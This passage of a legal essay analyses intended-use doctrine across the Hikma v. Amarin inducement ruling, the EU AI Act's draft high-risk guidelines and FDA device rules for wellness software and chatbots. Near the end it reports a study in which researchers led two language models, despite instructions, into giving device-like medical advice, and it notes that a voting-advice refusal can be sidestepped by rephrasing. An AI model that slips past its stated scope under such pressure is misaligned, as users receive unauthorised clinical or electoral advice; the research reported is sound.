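- The company knows that the acts it induces are patent infringement.
- The company takes "active steps" to encourage the infringement.

Only the active steps were in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court.

Amarin based its case on several Hikma documents. The label described a clinical study in which some patients took statins, and it omitted an old warning that the drug's effect on heart disease was unknown. The patient leaflet mentioned side effects in people with heart disease and noted that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for unlisted purposes. Hikma's website listed the drug under "hypertriglyceridemia", a broader condition than the one on the label, and gave its "AB" rating, meaning it is equivalent to the brand when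 used as labelled. Press releases called the product "generic Vascepa" and quoted Vascepa's total sales, which came from both uses.

A trial judge in Delaware dismissed the suit, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, revived it in 2024. The court agreed that the label alone did not induce infringement. But at that early stage a plaintiff only has to make a plausible allegation, and the court thought a doctor could plausibly read the label, website and press releases together as encouragement to prescribe the generic for any approved use. It had taken a similar approach in *GlaxoSmithKline v. Teva* (2021), where it upheld a jury verdict against a generic manufacturer partly because of press releases that called the product a "generic equivalent".

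Reading the documents together can reveal encouragement that no single document contains, because a company that wants customers for a forbidden use can spread the message across several documents and leave customers to piece it together. But someone who already suspects such a message can also see one in a list of harmless statements.

### Why the Supreme Court required affirmative encouragement

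On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Federal Circuit, holding that Amarin had failed to state a claim for active inducement. Justice Jackson wrote that the lower court had focused on the wrong people, because the key question is whether the defendant actively encouraged infringement, "not merely how others may understand" its statements. She explained that a statement could stimulate infringement without being designed to. The patent statute covers anyone who "actively induces" infringement, and a looser reading could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

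She then found an innocent explanation for much of Amarin's evidence. The law required Hikma's label to match Amarin's apart from the patented use, and Amarin itself had removed the old warning. Calling a drug the generic equivalent of a brand was truthful and normal in the industry. The label left out any mention of heart disease, and the press releases left out the fact that the approval was limited, but omissions could not amount to active steps.

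The rest was too vague. Jackson called the leaflet's warning and disclaimer "implausibly roundabout" ways to encourage doctors. She compared the website's heading to describing a leukaemia drug as a cancer drug, and noted that the website also stated that the generic was not approved for all of Vascepa's uses. The sales figures were even weaker evidence. To be encouraged by them, a doctor would have had to look up press releases written for investors, work out that the total included sales for the patented use, and take this as a hint to prescribe the generic for that use.

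Jackson considered the statements both separately and together, so the decision does not stop plaintiffs from combining evidence, but at least one item or the combination must amount to encouragement. She also rejected Hikma's argument that encouragement has to be express. The name of StreamCast's program for Napster users, OpenNap, had been suggestive enough to count. But implicit encouragement must be affirmative and clear to the relevant audience.

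That last requirement is hard to reconcile with *Grokster*, in which the Court's evidence of purpose included advertising designs that customers may never have seen. One way to make the cases consistent is to accept internal documents as proof of purpose but also require some outward act. The Court did not have to resolve this, because Hikma had not disputed that Amarin plausibly alleged intent.

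Private plaintiffs will also find it harder to reach those documents, because they must make a plausible allegation before they can demand a company's internal records. The clearest evidence of encouragement may be in those records. Amarin obtained some material after the Federal Circuit revived its case. The court withdrew its 2024 opinion and returned the case to Delaware on 15 July 2026 (*Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc.*). Steptoe's *Supreme Court Reinforces Inducement Pleading Standard* reports that Amarin may try to use the material in an amended complaint.

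The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make inducement harder to allege in patent cases about technologies other than medicines, and perhaps in related fields such as trademark law. But it notes that generic drug manufacturers still run some risk of liability for inducement.

An AI developer's position would be stronger than Hikma's in one way, because an acceptable-use policy forbids the dangerous use, whereas Hikma's label only omitted the use at issue. It would be weaker in another, because the law dictated most of Hikma's label, but no statute prescribes which examples a developer publishes. A general boast that a model finds security flaws would probably be too vague for inducement, because many lawful customers want that service. A tutorial on breaking into a company's network without permission would be clear and affirmative encouragement, even if the policy forbade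 such break-ins.

The law on user support is harder to apply to chatbots. Grokster and StreamCast helped people who asked how to play copyrighted files, and the Court treated their replies as a clear message from the companies. A chatbot that explains how to do a forbidden task is also answering a request for help, but no employee has read the request or chosen the answer. None of these rulings decides whether that answer is an active step by the developer. People harmed by such answers can also sue under product liability or consumer-protection law, where they don't have to prove inducement.

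### Should regulators be equally cautious?

None of the six cases interpreted a law that classifies a product by its intended use. Companies can still argue that regulators should have to meet the same standard, because classification can lead to penalties as severe as those that follow a finding of liability. Facteau and Fabian, the executives who marketed the sinus device, were convicted of crimes and fined heavily, and Teiman went to prison for selling cream chargers as a drug. Even without a prosecution, a company may have to withdraw a useful product until it has paid for trials.

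The justices' worry about "trenching on regular commerce" applies here too. If a company can't predict which truthful statement a regulator will quote, it may stop publishing useful information. On this view, a regulator should not base a classification on a company's knowledge of misuse, its silence or its vague remarks if a court would reject them as proof of inducement. The FDA already accepts part of this view, agreeing that knowledge of off-label prescribing is not enough alone.

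Secondary liability and classification have different purposes. Secondary liability holds a company responsible for what someone else did, so it is fair to require that the company culpably participated. Classification decides which duties the company must meet for its own product, even if nobody else did anything wrong. Doctors who prescribe off-label break no law, so a manufacturer that promotes the practice isn't inducing a crime, but it may still need approval. If the Friday customer lived where inhaling the gas is legal, the shop owner could not be an accomplice to a crime, but she could still be selling an unapproved drug.

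The case of the surgeons' gloves in the rodent-infested store shows what regulators would lose under an inducement standard. Selling the gloves to a customer that wanted them only for medical use was good evidence of what they were for, but it was an ordinary commercial act and would not have counted as an active step under *Hikma*. Patients needed clean gloves whether or not the manufacturer had encouraged anyone.

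Regulators can draw a further argument from *Hikma* itself. Amarin wanted the Court to borrow a test from a free-speech case about government threats, which depended on how a listener could reasonably understand the official's conduct. Jackson refused because the patent statute requires active inducement. By the same reasoning, a court should not read an active-inducement requirement into a drug law whose definition depends on what an article is "intended for". Hikma had not contested intent at that stage, so Amarin's claim failed for lack of encouragement, which that definition doesn't mention.

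*Cox* helps companies more, because the Court restricted how a plaintiff may prove intent. But the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges developed that liability, so they can keep it narrow, whereas Congress wrote intended use into the drug law. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* reports that Jackson, in a separate opinion, objected that the Mexican government was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". That objection does not apply to a regulator enforcing a statute that already sets duties for a product.

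The reply is convincing about what the law requires, but the concern about severity remains. If classification requires a developer to test its model and keep records, a mistake wastes money and time, and a regulator can reasonably act on evidence that would never prove inducement. If it leads to a criminal charge or an effective ban, there is a much stronger case for demanding clear evidence that the developer sought the forbidden use.

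## Can terms of service keep a general-purpose system out of the EU's high-risk category?

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose, much as US law classifies drugs. A system intended for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, is high-risk even if it has never harmed anyone. The provider of a general chatbot might try to avoid the resulting duties by excluding those uses in its terms of service. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines under which such an exclusion fails if the provider's other materials promote the use.

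### How the Act defines purpose and misuse

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, along with the context and conditions of that use. The provider therefore chooses the purpose, but a regulator can hold the provider to what it tells customers outside the contract. The definition doesn't mention terms of service or usage policies, which presumably count as statements, and it doesn't rank them above sales materials.

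Reasonably foreseeable misuse, as Article 3(13) defines it, falls outside a system's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising meetings, and a manager pastes in forty job applications and asks for the best three. The company could have foreseen this use, but that alone does not make the tool a hiring system. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly once a system is high-risk, because the provider's risk management must then cover it as well as the intended purpose.

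Both concepts come from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer generally assesses a product before selling it. The definition of intended purpose closely follows the one for medical devices. A 1993 directive based a device's intended purpose on its label, instructions and promotional materials, and the 2017 regulation that replaced it added sales materials and statements.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the older directive in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, and a competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, sports equipment that measures the functioning of the body would need certification too. In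 *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the Court held that software that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug combinations or doses is a medical device because of its purpose, even though it does not act on the body.

*Brain Products* helps providers of general-purpose systems because it shows that a product's capability does not determine its classification. But the Court was interpreting the directive and did not have to decide whether BioSemi's denial of a medical purpose was sincere. Neither case settles what happens when a manufacturer's disclaimer conflicts with its advertising.

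### Which products and uses the category covers

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A chatbot can therefore be classed as high-risk, but not the model inside it, and a company that develops both has duties for each. If another company builds a recruitment service on the same model, that service is a separate system with its own provider.

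The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, as well as systems intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can add uses only through a formal amending procedure.

Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is high-risk. In the Annex III part of its draft, the European Commission says a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter can avoid the high-risk duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. It would be high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself, or if it compared applicants' CVs with the description and recommended candidates. A tool that assesses companies' credit from their accounts is not high-risk as long as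 its provider doesn't intend it to evaluate individuals' personal finances. A provider can therefore limit a system's purpose, as long as the limit accurately describes what the provider is selling.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Jones Day's *Draft EU guidelines clarify when AI systems are high-risk* (2026) also mentions registration in an EU database.

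Annex III does not list the most dangerous uses that acceptable-use policies forbid, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, so promoting a chatbot for those uses would not make it high-risk under the annex. The Act addresses some severe risks separately. It imposes duties on the most advanced models, as described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and bans some systems, such as the sexual deepfake systems described in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. For uses like hacking, the draft guidelines are therefore useful mainly as an example of how a regulator might interpret a disclaimer.

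### What the draft requires of providers

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with intended purpose. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. It should have issued the guidelines by 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. A provider that intends several uses should describe each, so that an authority can see whether any is high-risk.

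Paragraph 12 applies this to systems with many purposes. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. It considers this especially appropriate when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, as well as those listed in Article 3(12).

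Under the same paragraph, "merely asserting" that high-risk uses are excluded, for example in the terms of service, is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes those uses. The provider must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

A developer might advertise a chatbot as an assistant for every office task without mentioning recruitment. A chatbot can easily compare CVs, so paragraph 12 would make hiring part of its intended purpose. If the developer adds "not for recruitment decisions" to its terms but publishes a customer story about a retailer that used the chatbot to shortlist 2,000 applicants, the exclusion fails. If it then withdraws the story and repeats the exclusion in its instructions and sales materials, the chatbot should fall outside the high-risk category, even though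 it can still compare CVs.

DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider takes clear and coherent steps to exclude those purposes. The law firm thinks this "may set a high bar", because many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. To exclude these uses, such a provider would have to change its marketing as well as its contract.

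This approach is much stricter than US law on inducement. In *Hikma v. Amarin*, the Supreme Court held that leaving information out of a label or press release could not amount to encouragement. But under paragraph 12, failing to exclude a use can bring a broadly marketed system into the high-risk category. The difference is easier to justify because the Commission is classifying a provider's own product, not blaming the provider for what others did.

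The rule on contradictory materials has firmer support in the Act than the presumption does. The statutory definition of intended purpose includes advertisements, so an authority can cite a recruitment example in one. The presumption depends on treating a general description as a statement that the system is for every listed use. That is reasonable for a slogan such as "automate any decision in your company", but harder to justify for "a helpful assistant". A court could object that the provider has not "specified" hiring, as Article 3(12) seems to require.

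Under paragraph 13, the provider itself assesses the system, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment. According to paragraph 14, other companies take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1) of the Act if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one that remains high-risk, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

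### Human review and the limits of the exemptions

A provider might allow its system to be used for recruitment only if a person reviews the result, as OpenAI's usage policies do. According to paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement cannot change the area in which a provider intends a system to be used, so recruitment would remain part of the system's purpose.

Human involvement can still help a provider qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3). The exemption covers systems that fall within a listed use but only perform a narrow procedural task, improve completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for a later assessment. The provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance at work.

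Paragraph 90 limits the exemption further. A program that only sorts job applications into folders might qualify on its own, but not as part of a larger system that materially influences decisions about individual applicants. The Commission applies the same limit to AI agents, which are programs that carry out linked actions, when they work together for a high-risk purpose. Without this limit, a provider could split a hiring system into several harmless-looking parts and claim an exemption for each.

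If an authority thinks a provider has wrongly claimed an exemption, it can examine the system and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

### A chatbot that refuses to give voting advice

The draft's discussion of elections shows how safeguards can support a disclaimer. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The Commission explains in paragraph 437 that such a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general recommendation feed that includes some political posts is therefore not high-risk, although it may well affect what people think.

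The Commission also excludes general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections from the high-risk category. It gives the example of a chatbot that clearly tells users it cannot give voting advice. Another chatbot might provide only neutral facts, such as how to register, when to vote and where to find the parties' official websites. But a chatbot that a political party uses to persuade voters is high-risk, and so is an application that asks about a voter's opinions and recommends the closest party.

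The chatbot's refusals are better evidence of the developer's intent than the terms alone, because they change what users can get from the product. Adding a ban to the terms takes almost no effort. Training the chatbot to refuse and checking that it does takes work, and may make the product less attractive to some customers. A developer would have little reason to do this if it secretly wanted voters to use the chatbot for advice.

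The legal basis for considering refusals is less obvious, because Article 3(12) refers to information the provider supplies, not to the system's behaviour. A provider can probably solve this by describing the safeguards in its technical documentation. An authority could then test whether the description is accurate. Refusals would not help a provider that advertised the same chatbot as a way to win votes. In paragraph 441, the Commission mentions advertising as evidence of intended use and considers it irrelevant whether the system changes anyone's vote.

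In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the clarification about chatbots but calls it "somewhat buried" in the draft. The organisation takes it to mean that a general chatbot with no safeguard against answering election questions can fall into the same category as a dedicated voting-advice tool. It wants the Commission to say this explicitly and explain which safeguards are sufficient.

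This interpretation goes further than paragraph 437, where the Commission says that safeguards keep a system out of the high-risk category but doesn't say that every system without them is high-risk. A chatbot not trained to refuse might be only "incidentally capable" of influencing voters. But under paragraph 12, the same chatbot could be high-risk if its provider markets it for everything and never excludes election use. The Commission needs to reconcile the two paragraphs in the final version.

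An authority would also have to decide how reliable the refusals must be. A chatbot might refuse to answer "Who should I vote for?" but name a party when a user asks which one best suits a nurse who wants lower rents. Paragraph 437 does not explain whether one such failure matters or how to measure the failure rate.

### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft guidelines together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants authorities to consider contract terms and usage policies that actively limit high-risk uses, and asks for examples of sufficient limits. It also proposes that a system sold for general use should not be high-risk if its provider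 clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses.

BSA is right that the presumption could catch many ordinary products. A small company that offers a writing assistant may never have thought about border control or exam marking, but under a literal reading of paragraph 12 it would have to exclude every listed use that its broad description might cover. Many companies would probably copy the same long exclusion into all their documents. Authorities would learn little from it and would still have to look at each company's advertisements and examples to find out which uses the company was seeking.

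Under the draft, a general-purpose system can still remain outside the high-risk category if its provider limits it consistently, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply regardless. The draft also gives some protection to systems that are merely capable of a listed use. For example, a tool for comparing companies' bids does not become a recruitment system just because a bidder might be self-employed, unless the tool in effect selects or rejects the person instead of the bid.

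BSA's proposed rule would let a developer keep advertising a general-purpose system to recruiters as long as it stated that it did not specifically design the system for hiring. Nearly every developer of such a system could truthfully say this. Under paragraph 12, usage policies already count, but they cannot outweigh the provider's own promotion. BSA's request for examples is easier to accept, since a company should be able to tell whether it has excluded a use consistently enough.

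### When a customer changes the purpose

BSA also argues that a business customer should be responsible if it chooses to use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. It relies on Article 25(1)(c), which makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose to a high-risk one. BSA considers any high-risk use by a customer to be such a change. The original provider may not control or even see what its customers do.

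Shifting the provider's duties to the customer works well when the customer really has changed the system's purpose. Suppose a developer consistently excludes credit scoring from its chatbot's intended uses, but a bank connects the chatbot to its loan files and uses it to score applicants. It makes sense for the bank to take on those duties because it chose the new purpose, knows its applicants and controls how employees use the scores.

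The argument fails if the developer invited the use. A bank that follows the developer's published guide to scoring loan applicants has not changed the system's purpose, because the guide is part of the evidence of that purpose. Article 25(1)(c) cannot replace the assessment in paragraph 12, because someone has to determine the original purpose before deciding whether the customer changed it.

A clear exclusion can also help a provider after a customer has changed the system's purpose. Under Article 25(2), the original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one and supply the information needed to comply, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception protects a developer that did not want its system put to high-risk uses, but it may leave the bank with legal duties that it cannot meet without the developer's documentation.

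A provider must classify its system before placing it on the market, and BSA also argues that a general-purpose provider cannot meet the criteria for high-risk status at that point. But the provider already knows what it promises in its launch materials, even if it doesn't know what customers will do. Later advertising is a harder case, because paragraph 78 requires an assessment before release and does not explain what happens if the provider starts advertising the system to recruiters six months afterwards.

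According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the civil-society group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe also wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's duties. The group points out that a general-purpose model may become high-risk when someone deploys it, even if its original provider did not intend that. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but without them it is unclear whether a manager who asks an ordinary chatbot to compare five CVs makes her employer a provider, with many of the same duties as a company that sells recruitment software.

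The Centre also believes that some examples in the draft wrongly suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. A recruiter who formally makes every decision may still accept the chatbot's ranking almost every time.

### Has the Commission confused purpose with foreseeable misuse?

*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a statement by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), objects to the reference to foreseeable uses in paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but the Commission cites foreseeability as a reason to include a use in that purpose. The chamber also argues that a provider cannot describe every hypothetical application in advance, because uses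 change and AI systems may adapt after release.

The Commission can answer the first objection by pointing to the order of steps in paragraph 12. Foreseeability becomes relevant only if the provider has presented the system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, a customer's attempt to use the system for hiring is still misuse, however predictable. The meeting tool in the earlier example would not become high-risk, because its provider sold it for one specific task.

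Even so, the wording is loose. The Commission writes that high-risk uses will be included "in particular" where they are feasible and foreseeable, which suggests that they could be included even where they are neither. Making foreseeability a necessary condition, alongside broad presentation and the lack of an exclusion, would be clearer. Providers would then not have to rule out uses that nobody could reasonably expect.

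The difficulty of predicting every application is less serious, because a provider only has to consider the uses listed in Annex III. The list is long, though, and a small company may struggle to interpret it. The chamber asks for sample wording, positive and negative examples, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information needed to define a purpose.

Examples from the Commission would help more than sample wording, because providers could copy an approved exclusion without changing their advertisements. An example that placed an exclusion next to an acceptable sales page and an unacceptable one would show providers which marketing is consistent with the exclusion.

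The chamber also wants to let companies rely on their own assessment if they honestly document how their systems work, with sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. This is a reasonable way to treat past mistakes when the rules are so uncertain. But an authority should still be able to correct the classification for the future, because an applicant who misses out on a job because of a badly tested ranking system suffers the same harm even if the provider acted in good faith.

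### The status of the guidelines

The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups shared the concern about general-purpose AI. The European Partnership for Democracy expects the Commission to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In September, the Commission's service desk still presented the text as a draft on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 could still change.

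Even the final guidelines will not bind providers or courts. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could accept the rule on contradictory advertising while rejecting the presumption about broad marketing. Jones Day still expects market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. A provider that ignores them would take a considerable risk, especially if its website promotes the use it claims to exclude.

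The duties for uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In 2026, lawmakers postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October.

Some existing systems may escape the duties for longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft still uses the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, and BSA wants the Commission to move it to 2 December 2027 to match the postponement. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption may be of limited use to frontier developers, because they update their products often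 and a significant design change would end it.

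## When does a general chatbot become a medical device?

The EU's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, but US device law already covers software, including products built on general-purpose models. The FDA has had to decide whether health features are medical devices when their sellers say they are not. Its decisions so far concern narrower products than a chatbot, such as a fitness band and a phone app.

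### Wellness software, decision support and devices

Software, like any other product, is a medical device if its seller intends it for a medical purpose. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some software that advises health professionals. The FDA updated its guidance on both of these exclusions in January 2026.

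Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app that plays music to relieve stress is not a device. The agency also tolerates some low-risk products that mention a disease, such as one that promotes exercise because it may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* places this second group under enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to apply the device rules to it.

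The new guidance extends this tolerance to some sensors. A wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can be a wellness product if its maker intends the readings solely for wellness and has validated any readings that resemble clinical values. It loses that status if its advertising, user interface or functions refer to a specific disease, guide treatment or present it as "medical or clinical grade". The product may prompt users to see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

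Even an honest disclaimer may not be enough to bring a product under the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products. The FDA gives the example of a glucose sensor that its maker sells for nutrition and says is not for people with diabetes. The agency accepts that this is a wellness purpose, but the policy does not cover the sensor because it uses tiny needles and so is not low-risk.

The exclusion for professional advice has four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

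- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

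In 2022 the FDA treated software that offered a single recommendation as a device. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency has dropped that language and no longer intends to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA still considers urgency. It would not enforce the rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems for a doctor, but it would enforce them against one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

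A chatbot that advises the public does not qualify for this exclusion, however well it explains its reasoning, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. Its developer has to argue that the chatbot is for wellness or has no medical purpose. The wellness guidance is of limited help with that argument because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it does not specifically address AI products.

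### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP's fitness band has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after one calibration with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA disagreed and sent the company a warning letter on 14 July 2025 (FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025)).

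The agency argued mainly that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whether or not the seller mentions diagnosis. It had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not refer to those conditions. The app's design supported this reading because it showed the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP had also advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights".

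WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's conclusion. The agency cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work. WHOOP could not rely on the proviso on off-label prescribing, because it had no authorisation for the feature and wearers received their readings directly, without a doctor's involvement.

In August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP had refused to disable the feature. The FDA then issued its new wellness guidance, which includes an example very close to WHOOP's product, a wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse. On 17 June 2026 the agency closed the case (FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026)), citing the new guidance and the company's changes to the feature and its labelling. It didn't describe those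 changes, and it limited its decision to the modified version. In SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, chief executive Will Ahmed recalls that many experts had told the company its only option was to remove the feature.

The outcome weakens the letter as a precedent. In 2025 the FDA treated a blood-pressure estimate as inherently diagnostic and too risky for the wellness policy. Less than six months later it accepted that a similar estimate could be for wellness. A regulator that infers purpose from a product's output may change its mind about what that output is for. But the FDA said only that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. It did not withdraw its earlier reasoning or find that the feature had never been a device.

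### An exercise app that looked for Alzheimer's disease

SeniorLife Technologies had registered its app, SeniorLife.AI, as equipment for measuring exercise, a category usually exempt from FDA review before sale. But on its website, the company offered an AI "Mobility Health Agent" that "proactively identifies fall risk". A second agent used a five-minute eye-movement test on an iPad to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The company also told customers that its software could help a caregiver get "a quick pre-diagnosis".

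FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021* (2025), a warning letter of 21 August, concluded that screening for these conditions was a different use from measuring exercise and required FDA review. The company had also displayed the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved" in app stores without FDA approval. The FDA had written to Exer Labs that February about another app registered in the same category (FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025)).

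Promotion played a larger part in SeniorLife's case than in WHOOP's. One of SeniorLife's tests measured how an older person gets up from a chair, walks three metres and returns. A physiotherapist could use that measurement to follow a patient's exercises, but the company promised to find disease with it. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory warns in *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* that words such as "detect", "predict" and "screen" can bring a product under stricter rules even if its technical features stay the same. Such words could determine which rules apply to a general-purpose model.

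### What the FDA has said about general chatbots

The FDA has not applied this reasoning to a general chatbot. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisers, the agency wrote that foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, are not generally intended as devices. A company that builds a medical application on one may still be selling a device. The FDA also recognised that uncertainty about what a model may produce can make it hard to confirm the limits of a product's intended use, and so to decide which requirements apply.

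In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said of products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He wanted to guard against major safety concerns, but not to shut down such a product over one inaccurate result. His remarks indicate the agency's priorities, but they are not a legal test, and they leave open whether a chatbot that interprets a user's own blood test is still simply providing information.

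Commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's purview in September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. A government spokesperson told the publication that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) does count one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The consultancy describes UpDoc as a conversational system that follows a fixed medical protocol underneath, which may explain the different counts.

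Many companies avoid the question by limiting themselves to administrative tools and wellness advice. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom, for example, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It proposed judging risk by how far a product directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. According to Innolitics' summary of the paper, software that only supplies information carries little risk when it advises putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, but a great deal when it advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain.

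According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive if the rest of it pushes the user towards a particular action. The FDA would test whole realistic conversations, because a chatbot may start with general information and drift into telling the user what to do. The proposed tests include attempts to manipulate the chatbot into leaving its permitted scope, but a chatbot that refuses too much would also fail.

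These proposals would help the FDA evaluate a product that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) objects that the agency never explains which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA's paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also has no legal force. The agency states on the paper's page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change of policy.

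### Can instructions keep a model within its stated purpose?

A developer could try to keep its chatbot outside the device rules by telling the model not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025). They instructed two popular language models to stay within the FDA's guidance on decision support and gave them a range of medical scenarios, to see whether they could still be led to give the kind of advice that only an authorised device may give, and both readily did so.

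The finding undermines a developer's claim that a written instruction limits what its product does. It is weaker evidence of the developer's intent, since a model can fail to follow an instruction that its developer sincerely meant. The researchers were also trying to induce such advice, so their results don't measure how often ordinary patients receive it. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the result doesn't show how well current models keep to such limits. To find out, a regulator would have to repeat the test on the product as sold, including any filters.

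*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions, even though the models carry statements that they are not for clinical decisions. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

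### How a product's scope drifts

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has examined how a product can go beyond its stated purpose. The agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme for testing how its rules apply to medical AI. On 5 February 2026 it brought together companies, clinicians, patient representatives and other experts to discuss two real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by the MHRA, reports the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy.

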